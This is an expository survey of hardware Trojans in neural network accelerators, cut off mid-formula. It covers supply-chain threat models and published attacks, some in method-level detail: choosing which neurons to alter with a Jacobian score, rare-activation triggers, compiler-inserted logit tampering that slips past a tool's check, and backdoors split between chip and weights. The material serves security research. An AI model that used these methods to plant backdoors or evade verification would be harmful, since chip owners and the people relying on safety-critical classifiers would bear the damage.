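# Adversarial robustness of neural networks on chips from an untrusted supply chain

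## The chip supply chain and the ways a chip can alter a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as the name of the object in it. A training algorithm adjusts a large set of stored numbers, called weights, until the network gives the correct answer for most of a set of labelled examples. Running the trained network consists mainly of a very large number of multiplications and additions. Many products do this arithmetic on an accelerator, which is a chip, or part of a chip, built to run neural networks quickly.

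Adversarial robustness is the ability of a network to keep giving correct answers when an adversary disturbs its input or its computation. Most research has concentrated on the input. For example, an outsider alters a few pixels so that the network misreads a picture, and researchers look for a training method that prevents the mistake. This work assumes that the chip can be trusted. Clements and Lao (2018) argued in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* that this assumption no longer suits an industry that outsources design and fabricates chips around the world. Five years later, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) found in *Evil from Within* that the existing defences against hidden behaviour in networks all still relied on a trusted accelerator. According to *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), flaws that enter a design before fabrication can remain undetected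 until the chip is in use.

### How an accelerator computes a network

Consider a network that reads traffic signs from the camera of a car. Its input x is a list of pixel values. The network has n layers, and each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes the sums through a simple function. With a small change to the notation of Clements and Lao:

h₀ = x

hₖ = φₖ(Wₖhₖ₋₁) for k = 1, …, n−1

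z = Wₙhₙ₋₁

Here Wₖ is the table of weights of layer k, and φₖ is the layer's function, which often only replaces negative numbers with zero. The intermediate values hₖ are the activations. The final scores z, one for each kind of sign, are the logits, and the network's answer is the class with the largest logit. The letter θ stands for all the weights, and f_θ(x) stands for the whole network.

The chip computes these formulas by moving data between memory and arithmetic circuits. The weights of a large network do not fit in the accelerator's own memory, so they are stored in a separate memory chip (DRAM) and sent over a bus in portions. Small on-chip memories hold each portion while it is in use. Each multiply-accumulate unit multiplies a weight by an activation and adds the product to a running total. A weighted sum of a thousand terms takes a thousand such steps, and an accelerator works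 on many sums in parallel. Other circuits apply φₖ and write the results back to memory for the next layer.

*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on accelerators and defences against them, points out that this traffic follows a fixed schedule, without the conditional branches of an ordinary program. According to Warnecke and colleagues, the accelerator receives excerpts of the weights without any information about which network they belong to or how that network is built. This makes an attack harder, because the attacker's hidden circuit has to pick out the relevant values from a stream of numbers.

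Designers usually quantize the network first, replacing the 32-bit floating-point values commonly used in training with narrower ones, such as 8-bit integers that count steps of a fixed size. With a step of 0.01, the integer 5 stands for a weight of 0.05. In the usual signed format, an error in the lowest of the eight bits turns the 5 into a 4, which will rarely change an answer. An error in the highest bit turns it into −123, so the network computes with −1.23 instead of 0.05.

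### Four disturbances and two senses of robustness

An error can enter this computation at four places. Writing δ for a disturbance, the same network with errors in it reads:

h₀ = x + δx

hₖ = φₖ((Wₖ + δWₖ)hₖ₋₁) + δhₖ

z = (Wₙ + δWₙ)hₙ₋₁ + δz

The symbol δθ collects all the δWₖ, and δh collects all the δhₖ. The disturbance δx is any change an outsider makes to the input before it reaches the chip, such as by putting a sticker on the sign. If the chip corrupts the picture after receiving it, that change counts as part of δh, in layer 0. The symbol θ denotes the weights as the owner delivered them to the chip, so δθ includes only later changes. The logits z have their own symbol because an error in them reaches the answer without passing through another layer.

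Each hardware disturbance typically arises in a different part of the chip. A flipped bit in weight memory produces δθ. An accelerator that only runs networks does not update their weights, so the error remains for every later input until someone reloads them. A faulty adder produces δh, possibly for only some inputs. A circuit that tampers with the output buffer produces δz.

"Robustness" refers to two properties here. Input robustness means that the network keeps its answer when an outsider changes the input from x to x + δx, for every δx smaller than some limit ε. The chip computes correctly in this case, so δθ, δh and δz are all zero. The limit ε keeps the change small enough that a person would still see the same sign. Attackers have been very good at finding harmful changes within such limits, and the resulting inputs are called adversarial examples. Hardware robustness means that the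 network keeps its answer on a clean input (δx = 0), whatever errors δθ, δh and δz the chip produces.

Robustness to altered pictures and robustness to faulty chips do not imply each other. An altered picture can move the activations only to values that some nearby picture would produce. A faulty multiplier can move them to other values, for example by corrupting the eleventh layer while leaving the first ten unchanged.

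Which hardware errors the definition includes also matters a great deal. On a chip that nobody has tampered with, errors have physical causes and are mostly small and random. Lee and colleagues note that networks tolerate random noise so well that designers can build cheaper circuits that compute only approximately. Errors chosen by an adversary can do far more damage. In one attack described in the same survey, a search guided by the gradients of the weights needed only 10 to 20 flipped bits to reduce a quantized network to guessing. A network that tolerates thousands of random errors can therefore fail from a dozen chosen ones, and testing with random errors does not reveal this weakness.

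The disturbance from a malicious chip need not stay within any ε. It can depend on the input and be as large as the number format allows. If a hidden circuit can write to the logits, it can set δz = z* − z, where z* is any list of scores the attacker chooses. The final scores are then z*, regardless of the weights or how they were trained. Robustness against a malicious chip therefore always depends on some limit on what the chip can do, and that limit has to come from outside the network. It might come from the small space available for extra circuitry, or from a check that the suspect chip cannot influence.

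### From licensed design to delivered chip

The accelerator in the car begins as a specification, a document that describes what the chip must do. Customers, hardware and software designers and marketing staff all contribute to it. In *Trojans in Early Design Steps*, Polian, Becker and Regazzoni call this process somewhat chaotic and think an adversary who slipped a change into it would be very hard to catch. Someone working at this stage knows what the product is for, but the network may not exist for years.

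Engineers then describe the circuit in a hardware description language, at a level that specifies how data move between storage elements from one clock tick to the next. They rarely write the whole description themselves, and license the rest as third-party IP, which is a ready-made circuit design from an outside supplier. The licensed part may well be the accelerator itself. The supplier controls everything inside its block, and the buyer may know the block only as a black box, as *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) assumes. A change to one block can affect many products. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) states as a general rule that the earlier a malicious circuit enters the design, the wider its reach and the lower the attacker's cost. However, the supplier has no particular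 reason to know which networks its customers' customers will run.

The company that assembles the blocks employs designers, any of whom could be dishonest, and also hires outside specialists. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* points out that a firm hired to add circuitry for testing, for example, gets access to the whole design. Such a firm could hide a circuit of its own there.

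Software carries out most of the remaining design steps. Synthesis tools translate the description into a netlist, which lists logic gates and the connections between them. Physical-design tools then place the gates and route the wires to produce the layout, a geometric blueprint of every layer of the chip. *CAD-Base* (Basu, Saeed and colleagues, 2019) examined the tools used for synthesis, physical design, verification, testing and validation and concluded that all of them could be used for an attack, to different degrees. It demonstrated attacks on several benchmark designs, including a commercial processor, the ARM Cortex M0. Attackers can also exploit flaws in an honest vendor's tools. *HeisenTrojans* (2023) reports design files that are harmless in a sound tool but exploit a flaw in a vulnerable one to take over the machine. A company may also send its netlist to an external design house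 for layout. The design house then works without the owner's oversight, according to *Integrity at Every Link* (Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers).

The foundry, the factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, receives the finished layout and produces the masks that print it on silicon, so it can alter any layer. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) sorts the possible changes into adding, substituting and removing circuitry. It finds that the hard part of adding circuitry is finding empty space on a crowded chip and a path for a wire to the part being attacked. In the threat model of *Side-Channel Trojan Insertion* (2021), an attacker inside the foundry has the layout and the library of standard gates but neither the source description nor the netlist, and does not understand the whole design. The attacker can still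 recognise a cryptographic block because such blocks look regular. A neural network accelerator, with its many rows of identical multiply-accumulate units, is presumably at least as easy to recognise.

Reimann and colleagues use this difference in understanding to divide malicious circuits into two classes. The first class requires reverse engineering, which means working out what a design does from its gates or its geometry, but gives the attacker a controllable trigger and a large effect. Reverse engineering takes more effort as the chip moves down the chain, because each translation of the design loses some information about what it does. The second class requires no knowledge of the design, and an attacker can insert these circuits at any stage, but the results are cruder.

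Test and packaging firms handle finished chips, so they can hardly redesign the silicon, but they can pass a chip that should fail or put a counterfeit in the package. *Ten years of hardware Trojans*, a survey written from the attacker's perspective, includes the testing and distribution stages among its seven attack scenarios. After delivery, the car manufacturer or its supplier mounts the chip beside another company's memory chip and loads firmware and weights. Workshops and owners have physical access from then on.

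Ordinarily, a network is loaded onto a chip only at the end of the supply chain. Warnecke and colleagues stress that companies design accelerators such as Google's TPU and Apple's Neural Engine independently of the models that will run on them, and that the trained model usually does not exist yet when the chip is designed. An attacker in the supply chain can then either aim for general damage or build in a mechanism and supply its instructions once the network is known.

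Two arrangements give the attacker the network's weights, θ. Small battery-powered devices often need a chip tailored to one task, and *HAMLOCK* (2025) considers a customer who gives the trained model to the hardware maker for deployment. Clements and Lao consider a designer who builds the weights permanently into the circuit to save time and power. Anyone who can read the circuit's layout then has the entire network, though not its training data. An attacker who knows θ can calculate in advance, rather than guess, which small δθ or δh will produce a chosen answer.

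Published threat models differ mainly in which parties they assume are honest. *ATTRITION* (2022) assumes that the design house and the test facility are honest but the foundry may not be. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* treats the IP suppliers and contractors as untrusted, treats the company that assembles the chip, along with its tools, as trusted, and does not consider the foundry. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) treats either the foundry or an IP supplier as untrusted and assumes that an honest designer runs the final tests. Tehranipoor (2021), in the university lecture *Hardware Trojan*, reproduces a list by Xiao and colleagues of seven models built from three parties (the IP supplier, the chip developer and the foundry), which is the number of ways in which at least one of the three can be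 dishonest. The model in which all three are untrusted is labelled "commercial-off-the-shelf component" and describes the position of anyone who simply buys a chip.

### What counts as a hardware Trojan

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuit made during design or manufacture. Reimann and colleagues also require the change to be malicious, a word that turns out to matter in awkward cases. A Trojan has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it does once activated. If s stands for the state of the chip (its counters, temperature, supply voltage and so on), the disturbance that a Trojan adds to the computation has the form

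δ(x, s) = T(x, s) · p(x, s)

where the trigger T is either 0 or 1 and p is the payload. As long as T = 0, the chip computes exactly what an unaltered one would.

Lee and colleagues found a wide range of triggers and payloads in work on accelerators. Most triggers respond to a rare data value or a particular input image. Some require a sequence of rare inputs, and others respond to control signals, such as repeated access to the same memory address. Payloads change weights, interfere with the arithmetic, corrupt activations on their way back to memory, disturb the clock or rewire the connections between processing elements. Trojans can also leak secrets or drain a battery, but these attacks don't change the network's answers. A few Trojans are always on, so that T = 1 for every input. Ordinary tests would probably detect most Trojans of this kind, which is why they are uncommon, and the examples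 in the survey avoid detection by affecting only certain images.

Tehranipoor distinguishes functional Trojans, which add or delete components, from parametric Trojans, which change the physical properties of existing components by thinning a wire or weakening a transistor. *A Design Methodology for Stealthy Parametric Trojans* (Ghandali, Becker and colleagues, 2016) describes a Trojan made entirely of parametric changes, so a search for added circuits would not find it. The changes make a few rarely used signal paths too slow, and the chip gives a wrong result only when an input sends a signal down one of them.

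Manufacturing defects can produce the same wrong results, but they are unintentional and vary from chip to chip, while an altered mask affects every chip made with it. Tehranipoor says production tests miss Trojans partly because they target defects. The tests can check whether the specified functions work, but they can't check for every function that shouldn't exist, because the possibilities are unlimited. Testing every input would take too long, even for a single adder. An adder with 64 input bits and a carry has 2⁶⁵ possible inputs. Tehranipoor rounds this down to 10¹⁸ and calculates that testing them all at 100 million inputs a second would take 317 years. Without the rounding, it would take about 11,700 years.

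Fault injection means causing errors in a finished chip during use. The attacker may disturb the supply voltage or the clock, aim a laser or an electromagnetic pulse at the circuit, or make memory cells interfere with their neighbours. An attacker can inject some faults remotely by renting space on the same programmable chip as the victim. Fault injection can also work without any knowledge of the network. Lee and colleagues cite such an experiment, in which glitches in 0.1% of clock cycles substantially reduced accuracy. Clements and Lao distinguish Trojans, which are inserted while the device is being produced, from fault injection, which happens while it is in use. A shielded case or a steadier power supply may therefore stop fault injection but does nothing against a Trojan already in the chip.

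Firmware is the software built into a device to operate its hardware, so *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) counts malicious firmware among software Trojans. Tampered firmware can load the wrong weights or misreport an answer even when every transistor works as designed. The owner can replace the firmware but can't change the circuit of a chip whose wiring is fixed.

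A backdoor is a behaviour in which the network gives the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger is present and normal answers otherwise. An attacker who corrupts the training data plants the backdoor in the weights θ, and a faithful chip (δθ = 0) then carries it out correctly. An inspector with a copy of the weights can at least examine the part that contains the backdoor. If a Trojan in the chip supplies the backdoor instead, the stored weights are clean, and Warnecke and colleagues observe that a cryptographic check of the model finds nothing wrong because the model is unaltered outside the accelerator.

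### Two hard cases

Suppose a foundry deliberately makes memory whose cells lose their contents too easily, sells it as sound, and does nothing more. A year later, someone unconnected to the foundry discovers the weakness and uses it to flip bits in the weights of the traffic-sign network.

The foundry's part fits the definition of a Trojan, with a parametric change and no extra gates. The trigger is the stress that the later attacker applies to the weak memory, and the payload is the flipped bit. *Parametric Trojans for Fault-Injection Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware* (Kumar, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2014) describes a very similar Trojan, which changes the electrical properties of selected transistors in an encryption circuit so that a drop in supply voltage causes faults, with a probability of only 0.001 at a 20% reduction. The attacker triggers it from outside by lowering the voltage.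 *TrappeD* (Nagarajan, De and colleagues, 2020) showed in simulation that Trojans in the circuits around DRAM cells can also prepare the memory for fault injection.

The later attacker commits fault injection, and would be doing so even if nobody had sabotaged the memory. Rowhammer flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory, which exploits interference between cells. *RowHammer* (Mutlu, 2019) attributes this interference to packing the cells closely together. The case therefore contains two attacks by two parties, but only intention separates the foundry's part from bad luck, and intention cannot be detected by examining the chip. A foundry that deliberately and secretly skimped on the memory to save money would ship the same product, but it would not be a Trojan under Reimann and colleagues' definition because the foundry had no malicious intent. The difference would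 matter to a court, but it would not change the δθ that the network's owner faces.

The example also fits poorly with how Lee and colleagues divide hardware attacks. They separate attacks on the memory outside the accelerator from Trojans, and discuss the memory attacks on the assumption that the accelerator follows its design. That assumption can hold even when the memory chip next to the accelerator has been sabotaged. Some threat models for graphics processors also treat memory inside the processor's package as trusted. Placing memory there protects against someone who taps the wires, but not against the memory's maker.

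The other hard case is a design tool that inserts a circuit its user never sees. Polian and colleagues doubt that a large vendor would risk its business on such a tool, and consider it more realistic that an intruder in the design company's network would replace one module of the software with a malicious version. The tool would have to work unaided on designs its author had never seen. It would need separate procedures to find a worthwhile target, generate the payload, and hide the result from later checks.

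The corrupted tool is software and the attack on the company's network is an ordinary computer break-in, but the resulting chip contains a hardware Trojan because its circuit has been deliberately and secretly changed. This is true even though the designer approved the layout, since the designer did not know about the change. A circuit is not a Trojan just because it is hidden, however. Uncorrupted design tools routinely add buffers and clock wiring that no engineer looks at individually, and according to Polian and colleagues, one reported manipulation of a chip turned out to be an undocumented test feature.

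Detecting a change to a chip requires a reference to compare it with, and the right reference depends on where the attack happened. If the foundry is the attacker, the investigator can compare the chip with the layout. If a design tool inserted the Trojan, the layout already contains it and matches the chip, so the investigator has to go back to the source description. Even that comparison can miss a Trojan if it stops too early in the design process. *Malicious LUT* (2016) presents a Trojan for programmable chips that leaves the design formally equivalent to the source description until the tool writes the final configuration file, after which the payload is always on. With third-party IP, the source description is itself suspect, which leaves only the specification. Polian and colleagues note that if someone has tampered with the specification, no trusted reference exists.

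## Hardware Trojans built for a network known in advance

Researchers disagreed early on about whether an attacker would ever have a network's weights before the chip is made. *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* calls it impractical to assume that an attacker has access to the model, the design tools and the hardware platform. This is a good objection for a general-purpose accelerator, whose owner can load different networks, but a weaker one for a chip that can run only one network. At least one company now makes such chips.

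### Chips that hold a single network

The Toronto company Taalas makes a card called the HC1. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, its chip permanently encodes the language model Llama 3.1 8B in read-only memory, and TSMC manufactures it. The design is largely meant to save energy. AI Central estimates that ordinary accelerators spend about 90% of their energy moving data, and weights built into the circuit don't have to move. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported AMD's purchase of Taalas on 6 August 2026.

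etn.se's *Hårdkodad AI med galen prestanda* adds a detail that matters for security: Taalas adapts the chip to a new model by changing its metal layers, without redesigning the rest. The foundry prints those layers, so it receives the weights along with the layout. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes a similar design that encodes the weights in the three-dimensional arrangement of the metal wires. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) proposes "One Model, One Chip" and estimates that wiring in the weights makes stealing a model 25 times as expensive as when software stores them. That may deter a buyer who would have to take the chip apart, but it does nothing against a foundry that already has the drawings.

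The foundry would not need the drawings to learn the HC1's weights, because Meta publishes the weights of Llama. According to AI Central, the HC1 also has rewritable memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model to a task. The owner can change the activations by loading an adapter, so a Trojan calculated from the original weights alone might no longer work.

An attacker can also learn the network when a company hires a contractor to turn its trained model into a circuit, or uses a program called an accelerator generator to do so. *HAMLOCK* points out that an accelerator dedicated to a fixed model assigns each neuron (here, the part of a layer that computes one activation) to a particular computing unit at design time and keeps that assignment.

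### From one chosen picture to a few altered neurons

Clements and Lao describe their 2018 attack as the first hardware Trojan aimed at neural networks. Four months earlier, *PoTrojan* (2018) had claimed to be the first work on neuron-level Trojans, which it inserted into trained models. Clements and Lao altered the circuitry instead of the model. Their attack aims to make the chip misclassify one chosen picture without changing any of its answers on the owner's test data, which the attacker has never seen.

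The attacker first chooses the picture, x*, and a layer l to tamper with. Running x* through the layers before l gives hₗ₋₁, the activations that arrive at layer l, and running these through layer l gives hₗ. The Trojan will detect the picture from the values in hₗ₋₁. The attacker must still find a small change δhₗ to hₗ that makes the later layers give a wrong answer.

For this, Clements and Lao adapted an existing method for making adversarial examples, which alters as few pixels of a picture as possible. They applied it to the activations inside the network instead of the pixels. The method uses the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each logit responds to each activation:

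J[c, i] = ∂z_c / ∂hₗ,ᵢ

If J[c, i] is 0.9, raising activation i by a small amount raises the logit of class c by 0.9 times that amount. Let p be the class that the network currently predicts. When any wrong answer will do (an untargeted attack), neuron i receives the score

Sᵢ = β₁ · max(0, −J[p, i]) + β₂ · Σ_{c≠p} max(0, J[c, i])

A neuron scores highly if raising its activation lowers the predicted class and lifts the others. The attacker sets the weights β₁ and β₂ to balance the two effects. When the attacker wants a particular class t (a targeted attack), the score becomes

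Sᵢ = β₁ · max(0, −J[p, i]) + β₂ · max(0, J[t, i]) + β₃ · Σ_{c≠p,t} max(0, −J[c, i])

The algorithm raises the activation with the highest score, then runs the later layers again to check whether the answer has flipped. If it hasn't, the algorithm recalculates the Jacobian and repeats the step. The targeted version keeps a second list of scores for activations worth lowering. Once the answer flips, the accumulated changes make up the payload, δhₗ.

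An invented example with three kinds of traffic sign shows how this works. Let l be the last hidden layer, where z = Wₙhₙ₋₁ and the Jacobian is Wₙ. For the chosen picture of a stop sign, the logits are 6 for "stop", 4 for "speed limit" and 1 for "give way", and the attacker wants "speed limit". Raising neuron A by 1 changes these logits by −0.4, +0.9 and +0.1. Raising neuron B by 1 changes them by +0.3, +0.8 and −0.2. With every β equal to 1, A scores 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 and B scores 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0, so the algorithm chooses A. Each unit added to A narrows the gap of 2 between "stop" and "speed limit" by 1.3, so adding 1.6 to A changes the network's answer to "speed limit".

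That assumes A can rise by 1.6. Clements and Lao call this the unbounded variant and tested it on networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. ReLU's output has no upper limit except the one set by the chip's number format. The bounded variant uses tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. If A is already at 0.2, the Trojan can add only 0.8, which closes 1.04 of the gap. The algorithm then locks A and turns to B, which closes only 0.5 of the gap per unit. If B is at 0, raising it to its limit still leaves a gap of 0.46, so the attacker needs a third neuron.

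Clements and Lao only sketch some options for the circuit. For example, logic that recognises hₗ₋₁ could switch in the altered values, or the attacker could modify a few multipliers or activation functions to give wrong results for those particular values. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Network Operations* (2018) developed the last option and applied the same modified Jacobian method to the activation functions of every layer except the output.

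### How many neurons had to change

Clements and Lao tested the method on seven-layer networks for two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). The unaltered networks correctly classified more than 99% of test pictures from MNIST and more than 80% from CIFAR-10. They ran each experiment at least 1,000 times. The attacker's picture was either random noise or a real picture from the test set. A human observer would find the real picture less suspicious.

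The paper reports the altered neurons as percentages of a layer. The averages below, for real pictures and unbounded changes, are converted to approximate counts.

| Layer | MNIST: neurons in layer | Targeted | Untargeted | CIFAR-10: neurons in layer | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,680 | 28 | 27 | 28,800 | 98 | 81 |
| 2 | 31,360 | 19 | 25 | 50,176 | 266 | 216 |
| 3 | 11,760 | 16 | 5 | 18,432 | 98 | 66 |
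| 4 | 15,680 | 14 | 20 | 2,048 | 14 | 9 |
| 5 | 5,880 | 23 | 2 | 1,024 | 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 150 | 3 | 1 | 180 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

The attack succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs in these settings. In the results table, untargeted attacks on the MNIST network required altering 0.03% of the neurons in layer 5, or about 2 of 5,880, while obtaining a specified class required altering 0.39%, or about 23. The paper's abstract instead gives the 0.03% figure for obtaining a specified class.

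Bounding the activations made the attack harder. To make the network assign a random-noise trigger to a specified class, the attacker had to alter about 5 neurons in layer 5 of the unbounded MNIST network and about 89 in the bounded one. Using a real image as the trigger was harder than using noise and required almost nine times as many changes in layer 2 of the CIFAR-10 network, presumably because a trained network classifies noise less confidently.

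These small counts describe only the payload. The trigger also needs circuitry, and Clements and Lao don't report its area or power. A neuron in layer 5 of the MNIST network takes 720 activations from the previous layer as input, so recognising a picture from them could take more logic than changing two outputs. Two neurons correspond to two pieces of circuit only if the chip has separate circuitry for each neuron. On an accelerator that reuses its multipliers, a Trojan would have to alter a shared multiplier at exactly the right moment.

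The experiments were simulations that ran trained networks on graphics processors with the altered activations written in, and no chip was built. The altered networks gave the same answers as the originals on all the test data, as expected from a Trojan that responds to a single picture. Relying on a single picture also limits the attack, because the attacker has to choose it before the chip is manufactured. Clements and Lao suggest that a drug seller might make a diagnostic device misdiagnose selected patients, but those patients' scans don't exist yet at that point, so the attacker would need a way to feed the prepared picture to the device later. This is harder if the device takes its input from a camera, because two photographs of the same stop sign never have identical pixels.

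### Triggers that fire on ordinary inputs

Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan (2019), in *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures*, object that the chosen picture may never come up in use. Their attacker is a contractor who maps a trained network onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuit can be reprogrammed after manufacture. The contractor receives the weights and 100 validation pictures for checking the work, and uses the pictures to learn which activation values are rare but possible, such as values between 1,833 and 1,943 in one layer. When any activation in that layer falls in the chosen range, the Trojan replaces the next picture with one stored in advance, then waits for another rare value.

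The Trojan fired on 20 of 1,000 test pictures. It increased the number of look-up tables (the small programmable elements that form an FPGA's logic) by about 1% in one design and about 2% in another. The attacker no longer has to supply a picture, but the owner is also much more likely to trigger the Trojan by accident. At a 2% trigger rate, comparing 100 of the chip's answers with the original software's would miss the Trojan only about 13% of the time, if every substitution changed the answer. A test that measured only overall accuracy might well miss a drop of two percentage points.

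As a defence, the paper recommended dividing the layers among several unrelated contractors, so that none of them could judge whether a Trojan would work. Two years later, *FeSHI* (Odetola, Khalid and colleagues, 2021), by the same three researchers and two others, showed that this defence was too optimistic. Its attacker receives only some of the inner layers, with sample inputs and outputs for checking them, but can still find rare activation values because the values in each layer follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution that a small sample describes well. In the digit-recognition network LeNet, the range of one layer's values differed by only 2.73% between samples of 50 and 100 pictures.

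The attacker did not know the other layers, so the payload was much cruder. It set activations to zero, which affected LeNet surprisingly little. The Trojan had to zero 29% of the first layer's 3,456 values to make the network lose 10% of its accuracy, and 92% to make it lose 90%. Clements and Lao made their MNIST network give a chosen answer by changing about 28 of the 15,680 activations in its first layer. The comparison is rough, since their attack had to work on only one picture at a time and the networks differ, but it gives some idea of how much an attacker gains from seeing the whole network.

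On the physical FPGA, a Trojan that monitored the whole first layer fired 10 to 20 times per batch of 200 images, compared with 0 to 5 times when it monitored only one value. The 2021 paper's abstract gives the increase in look-up tables as up to 2%, but its results table lists increases of up to 6.83%. *SoWaF* (2021) presents another attack, which corrupts the arithmetic by shuffling weights and activations. The attacker is a contractor who has neither the dataset nor the final layer.

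*Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis, Kling and colleagues, 2025) again uses a trigger that the attacker controls. Spiking networks pass short pulses between neurons instead of ordinary numbers. The attacker sells the accelerator and trains the customer's network. During design, the attacker puts the Trojan into an arbitrary neuron circuit. Once the network exists, the attacker searches it for the neuron whose failure does the most damage, and a manipulated compiler assigns that neuron to the altered circuit. A specially constructed input makes the neuron emit a prearranged pattern of pulses. The Trojan detects the pattern and forces the neuron to fire continuously from then on.

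The search for a critical neuron matters because some failures do far more damage than others. In a simulated digit network with 1,790 neurons, the worst single-neuron failure in the second layer lowered accuracy by 0.61 percentage points, while the worst in the fourth lowered it by 89.29 points. Raptis and colleagues also ran the attack on an FPGA, with a network that recognises the four suits of playing cards. Accuracy fell from 85% to 25%, the level of random guessing, because the network answered "hearts" every time. The Trojan added 62 look-up tables to the original 44,704 and raised power consumption by 1 milliwatt. Finding the triggering input for one of the simulated networks took about two minutes, and none of the 1,341 ordinary samples for that network produced the trigger pattern.

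### Attacks through accelerator generators

By corrupting a hardware generator, one attacker can reach many networks without obtaining any of them beforehand. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) attacks FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a quantized network into an FPGA circuit with separate hardware for each layer. The attacker might be a dishonest developer, or anyone who controls a component of the compiler. They work without the user's trained model or training data, because the user supplies the network when running the compiler and the corrupted code can locate its final layer automatically. This largely avoids the problem, raised by Polian and colleagues, of finding a target in an unfamiliar design.

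The Trojan is inserted when the compiler produces the code that describes the circuit, so the model and its weights remain unchanged. It sits in the unit that computes the logits, where it briefly delays them and can alter them before the chip selects the largest. A counter triggers the payload on every Nth input in periodic mode, or on the Nth input and all later ones in persistent mode. In the notation used earlier, T depends only on the chip's state s, and the disturbance is δz. The payload raises the logit of one class, lowers it, or swaps the logits of two classes, which gives six configurations across the two trigger modes.

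Ahmed and colleagues generated accelerators for a small MNIST network and a larger CIFAR-10 network and ran them on a physical FPGA board. They set N to 5 and the amount added or subtracted to 255, and measured the following accuracies.

| Payload | Active on | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Raise the logit of class 3 | every fifth input | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Raise the logit of class 3 | fifth input onwards | 10.12% | 10.00% |
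| Swap the logits of two classes | every fifth input | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap the logits of two classes | fifth input onwards | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Lower the logit of class 3 | every fifth input | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Lower the logit of class 3 | fifth input onwards | 84.33% | 78.84% |

The paper reports accuracy, not the attack success rate, but the figures are close to what the Trojan should produce. A network with ten classes that always outputs "class 3" is right about 10% of the time. If it does this for every fifth MNIST picture and works normally for the rest, its accuracy should be about 76.4%, and the measured accuracy on the board was 76.20%. A permanent swap should make the answers wrong for two of the ten classes and reduce MNIST accuracy to about 74.4%, compared with a measured 74.74%.

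In the MNIST design, the Trojan increased the number of look-up tables by at most 6.71% and the number of flip-flops (one-bit storage elements) by at most 7.49%. In the larger design, the increases were at most 2.50% and 3.98%. Throughput fell by no more than about 3.5%. Most of the altered designs had slightly lower listed power than the originals, so checking for higher power would not have revealed them.

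FINN's own check missed the Trojan because it compares the generated design with a reference for a single input and resets the design each time, so a counter that must reach five never gets past one. Any test that ran a few hundred pictures in a row would have exposed the most damaging configuration. The experiments therefore reveal a gap in this check, but they don't show that the Trojan would survive careful testing.

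However, Ahmed and colleagues note that an attacker could choose a larger N. A 32-bit counter can delay the trigger for about 4.3 billion inputs, which is roughly four and a half years of continuous use for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second. No ordinary test would last that long, though someone reading the generated code could still find the counter. But the counter doesn't depend on the image, so the attacker can't aim the failure at a particular sign or car. Ahmed and colleagues plan to study triggers that depend on the input.

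Attacks also target generators other than FINN. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bhuekar on Gemmini, which generates accelerators with a shared grid of arithmetic units. In that attack, hidden instructions trigger bit flips in the network's parameters.

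## Backdoors divided between the chip and the model

A general-purpose accelerator is made before the networks it will run, which limits what a Trojan with a fixed payload can do. The Trojan that Ahmed and colleagues hid in the final layer can raise the logit of class 3 without its designer knowing the weights, but it acts on every fifth picture, whatever the picture shows. A chip that misreads only stop signs with a particular sticker needs some way to recognise the sticker, and that depends on weights that don't exist yet.

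Attackers can get around this by leaving the payload blank and loading it once the network exists, or by adjusting the network to suit a simple, ready-made circuit.

*Hu-Fu* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who supplies both the accelerator and the software that prepares networks for it. When the Trojan is active, the chip's adders sum only the products from a fixed part of the weights, such as the five that form a cross in each 3 × 3 block, so the chip runs a small network hidden inside the full one. The attacker first trains this small network to give wrong answers, then trains the remaining weights until the full network answers correctly. The circuit designer therefore needs to know only the positions of the small network's weights, which follow from the chip's layout, and not their values.

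In a simulation with CIFAR-10 pictures, the complete network was right 91.78% of the time, compared with 91.79% for an ordinary one. With the Trojan active, it mistook airplanes for cars and cars for airplanes in 92.6% of cases. The rate fell to 70.4% with a different accelerator layout, which left the hidden network only two of every eight input channels. The pictures need no sticker, but somebody or something has to activate the Trojan at the right moment. *HAMLOCK* calls the attack largely infeasible against remote devices because it relies on an external wire. This is a little unfair, because Li and colleagues mention a wire connected to a pin only as the simplest option and also list triggers based on sensors and internal logic.

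### A Trojan programmed after delivery

Warnecke and colleagues designed a hardware Trojan that leaves the factory inactive, with an empty memory. Once the chip is in a car and the network exists, the attacker copies the network from the device, calculates a few replacement weights and loads them into the Trojan. From then on, the accelerator uses these weights in place of the originals whenever it runs that network, but the owner's network itself is unchanged. With the replacement weights, the accelerator classifies a stop sign bearing the attacker's pattern as a right-of-way sign and classifies other stop signs correctly.

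The Trojan's memory is small, so the attacker needs a backdoor that changes as few weights as possible. If P is the pattern and f gives the predicted class, the problem is:

minimise ‖δθ‖₀

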